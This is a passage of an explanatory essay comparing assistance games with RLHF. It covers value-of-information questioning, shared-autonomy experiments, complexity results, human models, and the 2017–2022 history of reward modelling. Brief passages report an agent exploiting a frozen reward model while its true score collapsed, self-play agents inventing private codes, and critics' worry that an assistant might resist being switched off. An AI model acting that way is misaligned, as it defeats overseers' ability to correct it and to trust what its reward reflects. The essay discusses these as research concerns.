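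A separated learner can avoid much of this waste. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that keeps a set of policies that might be optimal and picks questions that reduce its uncertainty about the differences in reward between them. A baking robot using this method wouldn't ask about paint, since none of its candidate policies involves any. It also wouldn't ask how much Alice likes pie in general if the answer would raise the value of all three pies equally. This method gives the learning module information about control, but the pie example also needs information to flow the other way, because the control module has to take into account that an answer is coming.

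A robot that asks all its questions at the start also asks about situations that will probably never arise. Suppose there are a hundred such situations, each with a 1% chance of arising. Each question loses the robot 1 point, and the right answer is worth 20 points if the situation arises. Asking about all of them in advance loses 100 points and gains 20 on average, so a sensible robot that could ask only in advance would ask about none of them. A robot that can ask later waits until a situation arises and nets 19 points on average. Shah's robot could likewise put off the question about Martians until it had some reason to think they were coming.

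*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) contains a recent version of the calculation an integrated assistant would make. The assistant compares the value of acting now with the value of asking, which is the reward it expects from acting on the answer minus the penalty for asking. If the crust is ready and Alice is home, asking is worth 9 and going ahead with cherry is worth 2 + 8q, where q is the robot's probability that she wants cherry. The robot should therefore ask unless q is above 87.5%.

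Acting can also provide information, and the same method accounts for this by including the reward the assistant expects after a correction from the user. Suppose the three fillings are again equally likely and the robot reaches for the apples. If that is wrong, Alice stops it and names the right fruit, which takes away 1 point, the same as answering a question. She has to do this two times out of three, so the plan is worth 9.33 points on average, slightly more than asking. A correction is too late once the pie is in the oven. For simplicity, the method assumes that the assistant acts right after it gets an answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only with a second one.

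### Helping before the goal is clear

People also reveal what they want without being asked. In Shah's example, a kitchen robot starts with obvious jobs, like putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. When it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch someone bake from start to finish and help the next time. To help with the current pie, the robot has to learn and act within the same task. It also has to know enough about kitchens, and about what people are likely to want, to be confident that fetching the bowl is useful.

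Researchers have tested a similar idea with people in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control a machine together and the robot has to infer the person's goal from their movements. Most such systems help only after predicting a single goal with high confidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead treated the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP, so the robot could act on its beliefs about all the possible goals. In the user study, participants finished tasks faster and with less input than they did with a standard system that predicted first. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a tradeoff between speed and staying in control.

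*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extended this to a harder task, in which people used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork toward a bite of food. The joystick could control only a few of the arm's movements at a time, so people had to keep switching between modes. The system that predicted the person's goal before helping took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. The POMDP-based system turned the fork the right way and moved it toward all the bites at once, much as the baking robot makes a crust that suits every filling. Users said this early help was the most useful part, because positioning the fork took the longest. With this system, they finished faster and used the joystick less, and they preferred it. In a simpler grasping task, users were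 also faster with it but had no clear preference.

These experiments are good evidence that waiting for certainty can waste time, though they separated learning from acting less strictly than RLHF does. The robots that predicted first were still learning about the person's goal during the task, but held back their help until they were confident. The POMDP-based system also lacked some of the behaviors that Shah described. Solving its POMDP exactly was intractable, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation that chooses each action as if the goal will become known immediately afterward. This works well when the robot gets information without having to seek it, as it does when someone is steering with a joystick. A baking robot that used the same approximation would make the crust, but it would have no reason to ask a question, because it would always expect to learn the answer without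 asking.

### What the argument leaves open

An optimal player in an assistance game can't do worse than a separated learner, because every plan available to the learner is also available to the player, which can ask all its questions first when that is best. This holds in any assistance game, provided the player's prior and human model are correct, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. The pie and kitchen examples are toy problems that make the difference easy to see.

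Real systems are not optimal players, so either approach can do better in practice. Javdani and colleagues also had people wrap gifts alongside a robot that had to stamp a different box from the one the person was wrapping. With the POMDP-based robot, people spent less time idle and less time colliding with it than they did with a robot that predicted the goal before acting, but the results for total time were mixed. The predict-first robot could use better-optimized motion planning once it was sure of the goal, and this sometimes made up for its late start.

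Shah acknowledged this limit on TalkRL, saying that the paper writes down some mathematics and considers agents that are optimal for it, but not how to build them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies whether an assistant can learn an optimal policy in games with one exchange per round, including games where the person's preferences change between rounds.

The argument also doesn't show how much a chatbot trained with RLHF loses. Such a chatbot can still learn to ask before it answers, and the loss may be small in a short exchange, because the user can read a wrong answer in a few seconds and correct it in the next message. The pie example is closer to an assistant that works alone for hours, where much of the work is the same whatever the user wants and a wrong guess is hard to undo. We would need separate measurements to know how often language models actually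 ask and whether their questions help.

Shah said he would keep arguing for integrated reasoning at DeepMind. He did not plan to work on algorithms that optimize the paper's mathematics directly, because he thought that would be a less effective use of his time.

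## Why assistance games were hard to solve

Shah and colleagues described what an optimal assistant would do, which left the problem of computing its policy. Shah said on TalkRL that computing it is intractable because the assistant would have to keep track of every reward function Alice might have. Researchers found ways around part of this problem, but they also needed a realistic model of Alice, which proved harder to get. More fundamentally, Shah also doubted whether anyone can make a neural network reason the way an assistance game requires.

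### The cost of an exact solution

An assistance game is a special case of a wider problem in which two players work toward the same reward but each sees only part of the situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proved that this wider problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, or NEXP. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. In the worst case, any method will probably need doubly exponential time. If the number of steps grows as 2^(2^n), a problem of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 quintillion.

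The proof uses a game based on a tiling puzzle on an enormous grid. Each player learns the position of one square, but not the other player's, and names a tile to put there. They lose a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. They can be sure of avoiding this only if they both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so anyone who could find the best policies could also solve the puzzle.

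In an assistance game, only the person knows the reward parameters θ, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a POMDP for a single coordinator. Exact methods for POMDPs take only exponential time, but they warned that the coordinator has many more actions than the original players. The coordinator doesn't observe θ, so it has to give the person a rule that specifies an action for every value of θ. If the person has |AH| actions, the robot has |AR| and there are |Θ| possible values of θ, the coordinator has |AH|^|Θ| · |AR| options at each step.

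Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues illustrated this with a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). On each turn, the person and the robot each add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both earn a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe, which only the person knows. With three ingredients, each player has four actions. The coordinator then has 4² × 4 = 64 options per turn if there are two possible recipes, and about 4.2 million if there are ten.

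Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the person's rules. Their method plans backward from the end of the game, so at each step it already knows how the robot will respond to anything the person does. The person knows θ and can see everything else, so the method can directly calculate the person's best action for each θ and discard the rest. If the robot's plan σ starts with the action aR, its value in state s is

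V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aH of Σ P(s′ | s, aH, aR) · V_σ(aH)(s′)

The state s includes θ, the sum is over possible next states s′, and σ(aH) is the rest of the robot's plan after it sees the person do aH. This is a Bellman update, the standard way to compute the value of acting now from the value of what comes later. The new part is the maximum over the person's actions, which cuts the number of options per step to |AR|, or four in the cooking game. Replacing the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions allows for a person who makes mistakes.

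The table gives the time each method took to find an exact solution with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also adapted an approximate method that samples possible futures instead of working through all of them, and the largest game they solved had about 10 billion states. But their games had only a handful of recipes, and they acknowledged they were still far from handling the real world.

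These complexity results apply to exact solutions in the worst case. The policy optimization in RLHF doesn't find an exact optimum either, and an assistant can be useful without being optimal. The results mainly ruled out the methods that researchers would have tried first.

### Beliefs about too many possible wants

An exact belief needs a probability for each value of θ. This is easy with six recipes, but a hundred yes-or-no preferences already give about 10^30 combinations, and nobody knows how to list everything a chatbot's user might want. If the prior gives a value of θ zero probability, Bayes' rule will also keep it at zero whatever the person does. A main reason Shah has given for not working on assistance-game algorithms is that they rely on explicit probability distributions over very large spaces of reward functions. He said there were no great techniques for handling these distributions,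 and he expected human-level AI to arrive before there were any.

The best reply is that engineers can avoid writing the belief down by training a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on many simulated games with different values of θ. To score well, the network has to retain what it has observed about θ. The engineers only need a way to sample θ, which is much easier than listing every value. But this doesn't always work. Most earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried one with more than 10^400, a recurrent network trained with PPO gave no help at all, so they had to develop a more elaborate algorithm.

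### The assistive bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* is an early example of this approach. It grew out of an internship that Lawrence Chan began at Berkeley in 2017, when Hadfield-Menell suggested studying people who don't yet know their own reward function. Someone who has never eaten durian, for instance, can't say how much they would like it.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machine arms with unknown payout rates. Chan and colleagues tested a version with four arms and 50 rounds. In each round the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The person sees whether it paid, but the robot doesn't, so the robot can learn about payouts only from what the person suggests next.

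The standard approach is to track the robot's belief explicitly, but here the hidden state includes everything the person remembers as well as θ, so the robot needs a belief about the person's beliefs. If the robot has pulled each arm 12 or 13 times without knowing how often each one paid out, the person's memory could hold any of 33,124 possible records. An exact belief has to cover all of these, together with every possible set of payout rates. Standard POMDP solvers scaled very poorly to beliefs of this size, and Chan had to run one for hours to check the answers in some of the small test cases.

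The researchers therefore trained a recurrent network with PPO on simulated people who followed simple strategies. One strategy was to stay with an arm after a win and switch at random after a loss. Without help, this strategy does badly because it keeps abandoning good arms, but it lets the robot work out whether the last pull won. With the robot's help, this simulated person finished 3.5 points short of what the best arm would have earned on average, compared with 3.2 points short for the best strategy without help.

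The machine learning conference ICML rejected a first version of the paper in 2018. Its reviewers objected that the framework was general but most of the experiments were on bandits, and asked what the lessons were and whether any theorems supported them. Many also thought PPO was computing the human's policy, when it was training the robot's. The team narrowed the paper to bandits and added theory, and a conference on human–robot interaction accepted it.

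Chan reviewed the paper in 2026 in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He wrote that the setting might have been too simple to be interesting and that even a toy application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. He still thought it was important to model people who are learning what they want, but the paper had applied PPO to the whole problem as a black box and hadn't shown how to build such a model into a practical algorithm.

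As far as Chan knows, nobody in AI safety has really built on the work. He thinks this is mainly because assistance games never caught on, since they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings and the theory wasn't very fruitful. This is the view of one researcher who had worked in the field, but his own paper fits the claim that assistance games were hard to apply. PPO could handle the computation at this small scale, and the simulated people were the least realistic part of the experiment.

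### A model of the person

To train a reward model, a company needs people's judgments of finished responses, which it can collect once and reuse. Training a policy in an assistance game also requires predicting what the person will do after anything the assistant tries, including things no assistant has done before. Recordings of people working alone don't show how they would react to an assistant.

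Nobody can supply enough human time for the obvious solution, which is to train the agent with real people. Shah predicted on TalkRL that an agent trained this way for a million episodes, with a reasonable variety of people, would be good at working with people. Chan and colleagues used 500,000 simulated games to train a robot for each strategy. At one minute per game, a real person would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to play that many. People also get better at a game as they play it, so the behavior the agent is learning about keeps changing.

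Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself instead of with people, had produced superhuman players of Go and other competitive games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent's copy can exploit any weakness in its strategy, so training tends to remove such weaknesses. But in a cooperative game, two copies that understand each other perfectly get the maximum reward even if a human partner would not understand them, so training does nothing to correct this.

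*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of an AI that expects the other player to play well. In a competitive game, the AI expects a reward of 3 if its opponent plays well, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it chooses a move that earns 8 if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible outcome. Agents that train together can also invent private codes. In the card game Hanabi, such agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code no human would immediately understand.

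Even an exact solution to an assistance game can depend on the person using a code. In the best solution to one version of the cooking game, a person who wants soup makes tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich starts by doing nothing. The robot infers from this inaction that the person doesn't want soup, so it starts on a sandwich. A real person who wants a sandwich might just reach for the bread. Malik and colleagues found that the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught the robot in this way, but only about 70% of the time when the person chose as if working alone, and about 40% when that person also made mistakes. A small pilot study suggested that real people do some teaching.

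The natural way to fill the gap is to learn a human model from data. Carroll and colleagues used a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each of five layouts, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained an agent with PPO to cooperate with that network. This agent did much better than agents trained by self-play when paired with a separate imitation built from other recordings. It also scored higher with real people on most layouts, though by less. This was encouraging because the human model was crude enough to get stuck walking into its partner and needed a special rule to free it.

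Other researchers replaced the single copy in self-play with a varied pool of artificial partners. These partners can differ in how they play while all having the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient way to score. Every partner in the pool learns to make it, so an agent trained with them spoils the tomato soup of a person who dislikes onions. For an assistance game, the pool would need partners with many different values of θ.

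Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a pool of artificial partners across many computer-generated kitchens and included partners from early, middle and late in training, so that their skill varied. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. In games with 73 people on two layouts new to it, this agent scored higher than five alternatives, and players rated it as more adaptable. This is the strongest evidence so far that artificial partners can prepare an agent for real ones. But everyone in these games has the same goal, to deliver as many dishes as possible, and the agent is given that goal in training, so the experiment didn't test whether such partners can teach an agent to infer an unknown goal.

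### Learned programs

Shah's more basic doubt would remain even if someone had a perfect human model and unlimited computing power. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI systems will come from deep learning, which searches through a huge space of programs for one that scores well in training.
2. The intelligence is in the program that the search finds, so that program is what has to be uncertain about people's wants and learn from their behavior.
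3. Training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs, and many programs behave the same way on those inputs, some of which reason like a player in an assistance game and some of which don't.
4. Designers therefore can't dictate that the program will reason like such a player.

He said he would be excited about assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers write the reasoning themselves.

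The first premise has held up well, since today's leading assistants are all large neural networks. The second is a little too strong for systems that combine learned and hand-written parts. Laidlaw and colleagues combined a network with a search procedure they wrote themselves, so they could decide how the system used its predictions about the person, although those predictions still came from a learned program.

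The third premise is true of neural networks in general, whether they are trained with RLHF or assistance games, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. It also doesn't establish how often training finds the right kind of program. In one variant of the assistive bandit, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. The network that Chan and colleagues trained for this game first tried all the arms so that the person could see the rewards. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally kept pulling the arm it judged best. Nobody had programmed these phases. When the researchers trained a network with simulated people who already knew the reward rates, it skipped the first phase.

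Designers can also look inside a network to see what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's actions, and found that the network's internal state came to reflect the partner's skill. This falls well short of showing that the network will defer to a person in a situation unlike any in training. Shah's conclusion is therefore a good argument against the claim that assistance games guarantee safe reasoning, but a much weaker one against training agents in them.

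### Whether uncertainty only restates the problem

Some critics think that assistance games don't address the main difficulty. The assistant's eventual beliefs about θ depend on its prior, its human model and what it observes. By choosing the prior and the human model, the designer in effect chooses which goal the assistant will infer from any given set of observations. On this view, the designer still has to specify the right goal, though less directly, and the assistant's uncertainty is a distraction.

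The objection is strong because behavior alone doesn't show what a person wants. Someone who eats half a packet of biscuits every night may love biscuits or may be failing to stop. Both explanations fit the behavior, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that a prior and a human model are easier to get right than a reward function. A reward function written in advance has to contain every detail of what people want, while a prior and a human model can be somewhat inaccurate because the robot learns the details from evidence. Suppose a robot assumes that an owner who wants coffee reaches toward the grinder on 60% of mornings, and one who wants tea on 40%, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. If it starts out 50% sure that its owner wants coffee and sees eight reaches in ten mornings, it will become 92% sure,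 which is less confident than it should be but correct. However, no number of mornings would help if tea drinkers reached toward the grinder as often as coffee drinkers do.

The critics add that once the assistant has learned all it can from a person, it has no more reason to defer to them and might not let them switch it off. Shah accepts that an ideal assistant would end up pursuing a fixed reward function, but he doesn't think this is bad in itself. People distrust fixed reward functions because they expect the designer to get them wrong, and an ideal assistant would take great care to learn the right one. If it had billions of years ahead of it, he argues, it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning a single fact that had a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling how well things turned out.

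This answer depends on the prior and the human model being correct, and Shah agrees that nobody knows how to specify them. He sees assistance games as a description of what we want from AI, and doesn't claim they are a way to build it. He also concedes that a small error in the human model could be dangerous, but doubts it would easily lead an assistant to conclude that people don't mind being killed, because there is so much evidence that they do. Others replied that everyday actions reveal little about how people would rank very different futures. Letting the assistant learn from what people say would help, but words are vague and the assistant would still need a model of how people use them.

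The objection also applies to RLHF, since the Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how behavior reveals what people want. But the formula only has to describe how annotators choose between responses they are shown, whereas a human model for an assistance game has to predict everything the user might do while working with the assistant.

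## How separate reward models became standard practice

The line of work that led to ChatGPT began with contractors watching two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picking the better one. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic extended this method from robots and video games to chatbots. Their models are long out of date, and companies have since changed much of the training process, but their papers explain many of the choices that made separate reward models the normal way to train an assistant.

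### Backflips and Atari games

Earlier researchers had trained agents from human judgments, mostly in simple settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues did the same with deep neural networks, which can need thousands of hours of practice. Paying people to score all of that practice would have been too expensive, so the researchers had people judge less than 1% of what the agents did and trained a second network to predict those judgments and score the rest.

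Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practiced, using the reward model's current predictions as its reward. The system sent pairs of clips of the agent's behavior to contractors, who spent three to five seconds comparing each pair. The reward model trained on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an allowance for people choosing at random 10% of the time. The researchers trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which those models disagreed most. This was a crude way of asking informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

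On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Atari games were harder: with 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games, but they never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the game's own score, because contractors gave credit for any progress toward passing another car. The best-known result was a backflip, for which it wasn't clear how anyone could have written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

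The method was also cheap. A day of Atari training used about $25 of computing, and the five hours of labeling would have come to about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that using even fewer labels would save little, since the computing already cost nearly as much as the labeling.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) says that its method could be seen as an instance of the assistance-game framework introduced in a Berkeley paper the year before, with the human limited to stating preferences.

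Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training, which later became common practice. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally could go on forever. The researchers concluded that people should give feedback throughout training.

### The argument for separation

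The following year, three of the six researchers, all three at DeepMind, helped turn this method into a research program. Leike and colleagues argued for learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. They assumed that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

They gave four reasons for the separation. People don't have to react to everything the agent does. Engineers can tell whether a failure comes from the reward model or from the policy. They can also swap in a better agent when reinforcement learning improves. Finally, the learning algorithm, rather than the person, has to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of many earlier actions led to a good or bad result. Someone can taste a soup and say it is bad without knowing whether the cook added too much salt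 or burned the onions.

The reasons about feedback and credit assignment are good arguments against training a policy directly on people's reactions to each action, but weaker ones against assistance games, in which the assistant also infers a reward function and plans how to reach a good outcome. The other two reasons depend on having a separate reward model that engineers can inspect and reuse. Leike and colleagues wanted an economical approach because developers would be tempted to build unaligned systems if aligned ones were more expensive or worked less well.

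### From live labels to batches

OpenAI's researchers then tried the method on language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one set of tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labelers chose the best of four continuations at a time, which saved them from rereading the passage for every comparison.

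After training on only 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote continuations that beat the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The original model could already write passable English, so the labels only had to teach it a style. The researchers asked people to judge style alone and relied on the penalty for drifting from the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

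Summarizing was less successful, even with 60,000 labels per dataset. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labelers can check them quickly. Ziegler and colleagues thought the labelers had been judging something different from the quality the researchers wanted.

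As in 2017, the team collected labels for these summary experiments during training. They retrained the reward model 19 times during each run, and training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. Collecting labels this way seemed to improve the summaries, which won about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons against those from a model trained on the same number of labels collected in advance, but it made no difference for the style tasks.

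Even so, the team decided to stop labeling during training. The combined system was complicated, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. Engineers often had to switch to working offline to debug one part. Quality control was hard too, because by the time the team identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team proposed collecting labels in batches instead. They would gather comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and then collect more comparisons from the new policy.

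One bug showed how little the labelers could communicate. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text coherent. Labelers were following instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

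Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the batch approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback over the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

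Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The experiment showed that collecting labels in batches worked well enough, though it took thousands of labeler hours and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model. It didn't show that batches are better than live labels, because the team had also used larger models and taken more care with the labelers.

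### Training assistants

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models by applying the same method to the wide range of requests that customers typed into a test version of OpenAI's product. Annotators preferred the answers of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Annotators who had labeled none of the training data had similar preferences. These figures don't measure how often customers would have agreed.

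The training took very little computing compared with what OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. The table gives the amounts in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

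For a company with a finished language model, RLHF was therefore a much cheaper way to please customers than training a larger model. Ouyang and colleagues also worried that the training could make models less capable. They called this loss an alignment tax and warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high one. Their models did get worse at some standard tests, but mixing some of the original pretraining into RLHF removed most of the loss.

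A month later, Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, described its own assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters. At each turn a worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful one, and continued the conversation from there. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons this way. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of each pair.

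This arrangement was closer to an assistance game than OpenAI's. The workers had written the requests themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant. Their choices also determined how each conversation continued. In the harmful conversations, workers chose the worse replies, so the conversations kept getting worse. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply. But Anthropic still trained a reward model on the choices and then trained a policy against it, so the assistant never used its turns to find out what the worker wanted.

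Anthropic also brought back some of the live feedback that OpenAI had given up. For about five weeks, it updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week and gave the new models to the workers to use. This improved the data and the models. Workers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for real-world tasks.

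### What separation made easier, and what it cost

Because labels were collected in batches, contractors didn't have to keep pace with a training run, and researchers could check the labels before using them. But the labels go stale, because they describe an earlier policy's responses and the new policy may write things that no annotator has seen. The penalty for drifting reduces this problem. Anthropic's weekly updates were a compromise that provided fresher labels than a single batch and needed less infrastructure than continuous labeling.

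A company could also use one set of labels for many policies. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of every size up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, so other researchers could train reward models without hiring labelers.

But reusing a reward model has limits. In an Atari experiment reproduced by Leike and colleagues, researchers froze the best reward model from an earlier run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The score the reward model predicted kept rising while the agent's actual score in the game collapsed. Being able to swap in a better agent is useful but risky, because that agent may also be better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

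Engineers can test a separate reward model before they use it to train a policy. In Atari games, they can compare its predictions with the real score. Leike and colleagues showed that the two matched well in Beamrider and poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements and checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. Their larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people. When an improvement made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This revealed a bias toward longer summaries that engineers could then look for in the policy.

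In another check, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed fairly well for the first 150,000 or so training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This check can detect errors that come from the particular comparisons in each half, but not mistakes that all the annotators make. For example, annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, so both reward models could learn to give such answers high scores.

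The reward model was useful even without reinforcement learning. While collecting data, Bai and colleagues often had a language model write 16 replies and used the reward model to pick which one to show. This required no change to the language model, but it had to write 16 replies for every one used. Engineers could also change where the judgments came from and keep the rest of the method. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* did this by replacing people's judgments of harmlessness with a model's.

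Both halves of the method used tools that machine learning engineers already had. Training a reward model is ordinary supervised learning, and PPO had been available since 2017. But the method required running several large networks at once, since PPO also trains a network to estimate future reward. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine the reward model and the policy in a single network, which might have saved computation and improved the reward model, but none of the attempts worked. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million practice responses for the policy, so the network either performed one task badly or overfit the labels. These attempts did not test an assistance game, because the network would have held two separate functions and the policy would still have treated the reward as fixed.

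Developers also didn't need to model how users would react. Each training episode ended after one response, so Ouyang and colleagues needed only a list of customers' prompts. The drawback was that training ignored users' replies. Anthropic's records included these replies, but the reward model scored each response without taking into account what the user said next.

Pretrained language models made this easier, because the policy and the reward model could both start from the same network. But penalizing the policy for drifting from that network also limits what training can achieve. When Ouyang and colleagues increased the penalty to recover lost test performance, the reward fell significantly and some test scores still didn't fully recover.

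### Why companies chose it

The simplest explanation is that RLHF was practical and assistance games were not. In a review of alternatives, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind gave assistance games about a page and made two objections. The first was the familiar problem that designers still have to specify a prior. The second was that computing the optimal solution is "not realistic", because nobody can prescribe how the user will behave. In an efficient solution, the user might send θ, the parameters of the reward function, to the assistant in an agreed code, but a user who knew θ that well could have written down the reward function in the first place.

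The objection about users' behavior is strong against the optimal joint pair of policies but weaker against a best response to a model of human behavior, because that model only has to predict what people will do rather than prescribe it. Reward modeling has a similar problem with priors. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a reward model might need the right built-in assumptions to judge unfamiliar cases. They also said that two insights from assistance games had influenced their plan: an agent can work toward a reward it doesn't directly observe, and people need efficient ways to communicate what they want.

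They supported their assessment with arguments but no experiments. The best practical evidence comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who gave up live labeling because it was too hard to engineer, even though it produced better summaries. An assistant that learned from people in the middle of each task would probably have been even harder to build. This is an inference from a related problem, but it rests on reasons that engineers recorded at the time.

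RLHF's fit with pretrained models can explain only part of the history. Christiano and colleagues developed their method on robots and Atari games, without a pretrained language model. The fit helps explain why the method spread so quickly once companies had such models and wanted them to follow instructions. But an assistance game could also start from a pretrained policy, so RLHF's advantage was largely that it didn't need a simulated user as well.

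Personal connections mattered too. Four of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper also co-wrote the 2022 papers about assistants: Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on OpenAI's, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown on Anthropic's. Assistance games came from a different group, at Berkeley. People tend to build on what has already worked for them, which may explain why two competing companies used such similar methods. But the researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind knew about assistance games and cited them, and Shah, who had worked on them at Berkeley, joined DeepMind.

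Commercial success came too late to explain the original choice. All of these papers on human feedback appeared before ChatGPT, and the first few concerned games and short texts, not commercial products. By early 2022, OpenAI had paying customers whose prompts it could train on, and Ouyang and colleagues valued the chance to learn what worked in real use. Once that system existed, another method would have had to improve on it enough to justify the switch. Customers' satisfaction with RLHF is evidence that it was useful, but it doesn't show how an assistant trained another way would have done.

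Practicality has the most direct support of these explanations, and it helps explain why the others had any effect. Researchers carried RLHF from one company to another because it had worked, and companies could sell the results because it was cheap to add to a finished model. But none of these experiments included an assistant trained in an assistance game. The researchers compared RLHF with imitation, better prompts, training on public datasets and automatic measures of summary quality. At DeepMind, at least, researchers considered assistance games and chose something else. That was a reasonable decision about where to spend effort, but it isn't evidence that assistance games would have performed worse, because these companies never ran a fair comparison.

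## AssistanceZero and other recent attempts to solve assistance games

While companies built on RLHF, a few researchers kept working on assistance games. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley published AssistanceZero, an algorithm that trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, though the assistant couldn't see the plans. In 2026, two other groups proved that some much simpler assistance games have efficient solutions.

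### The house-building game

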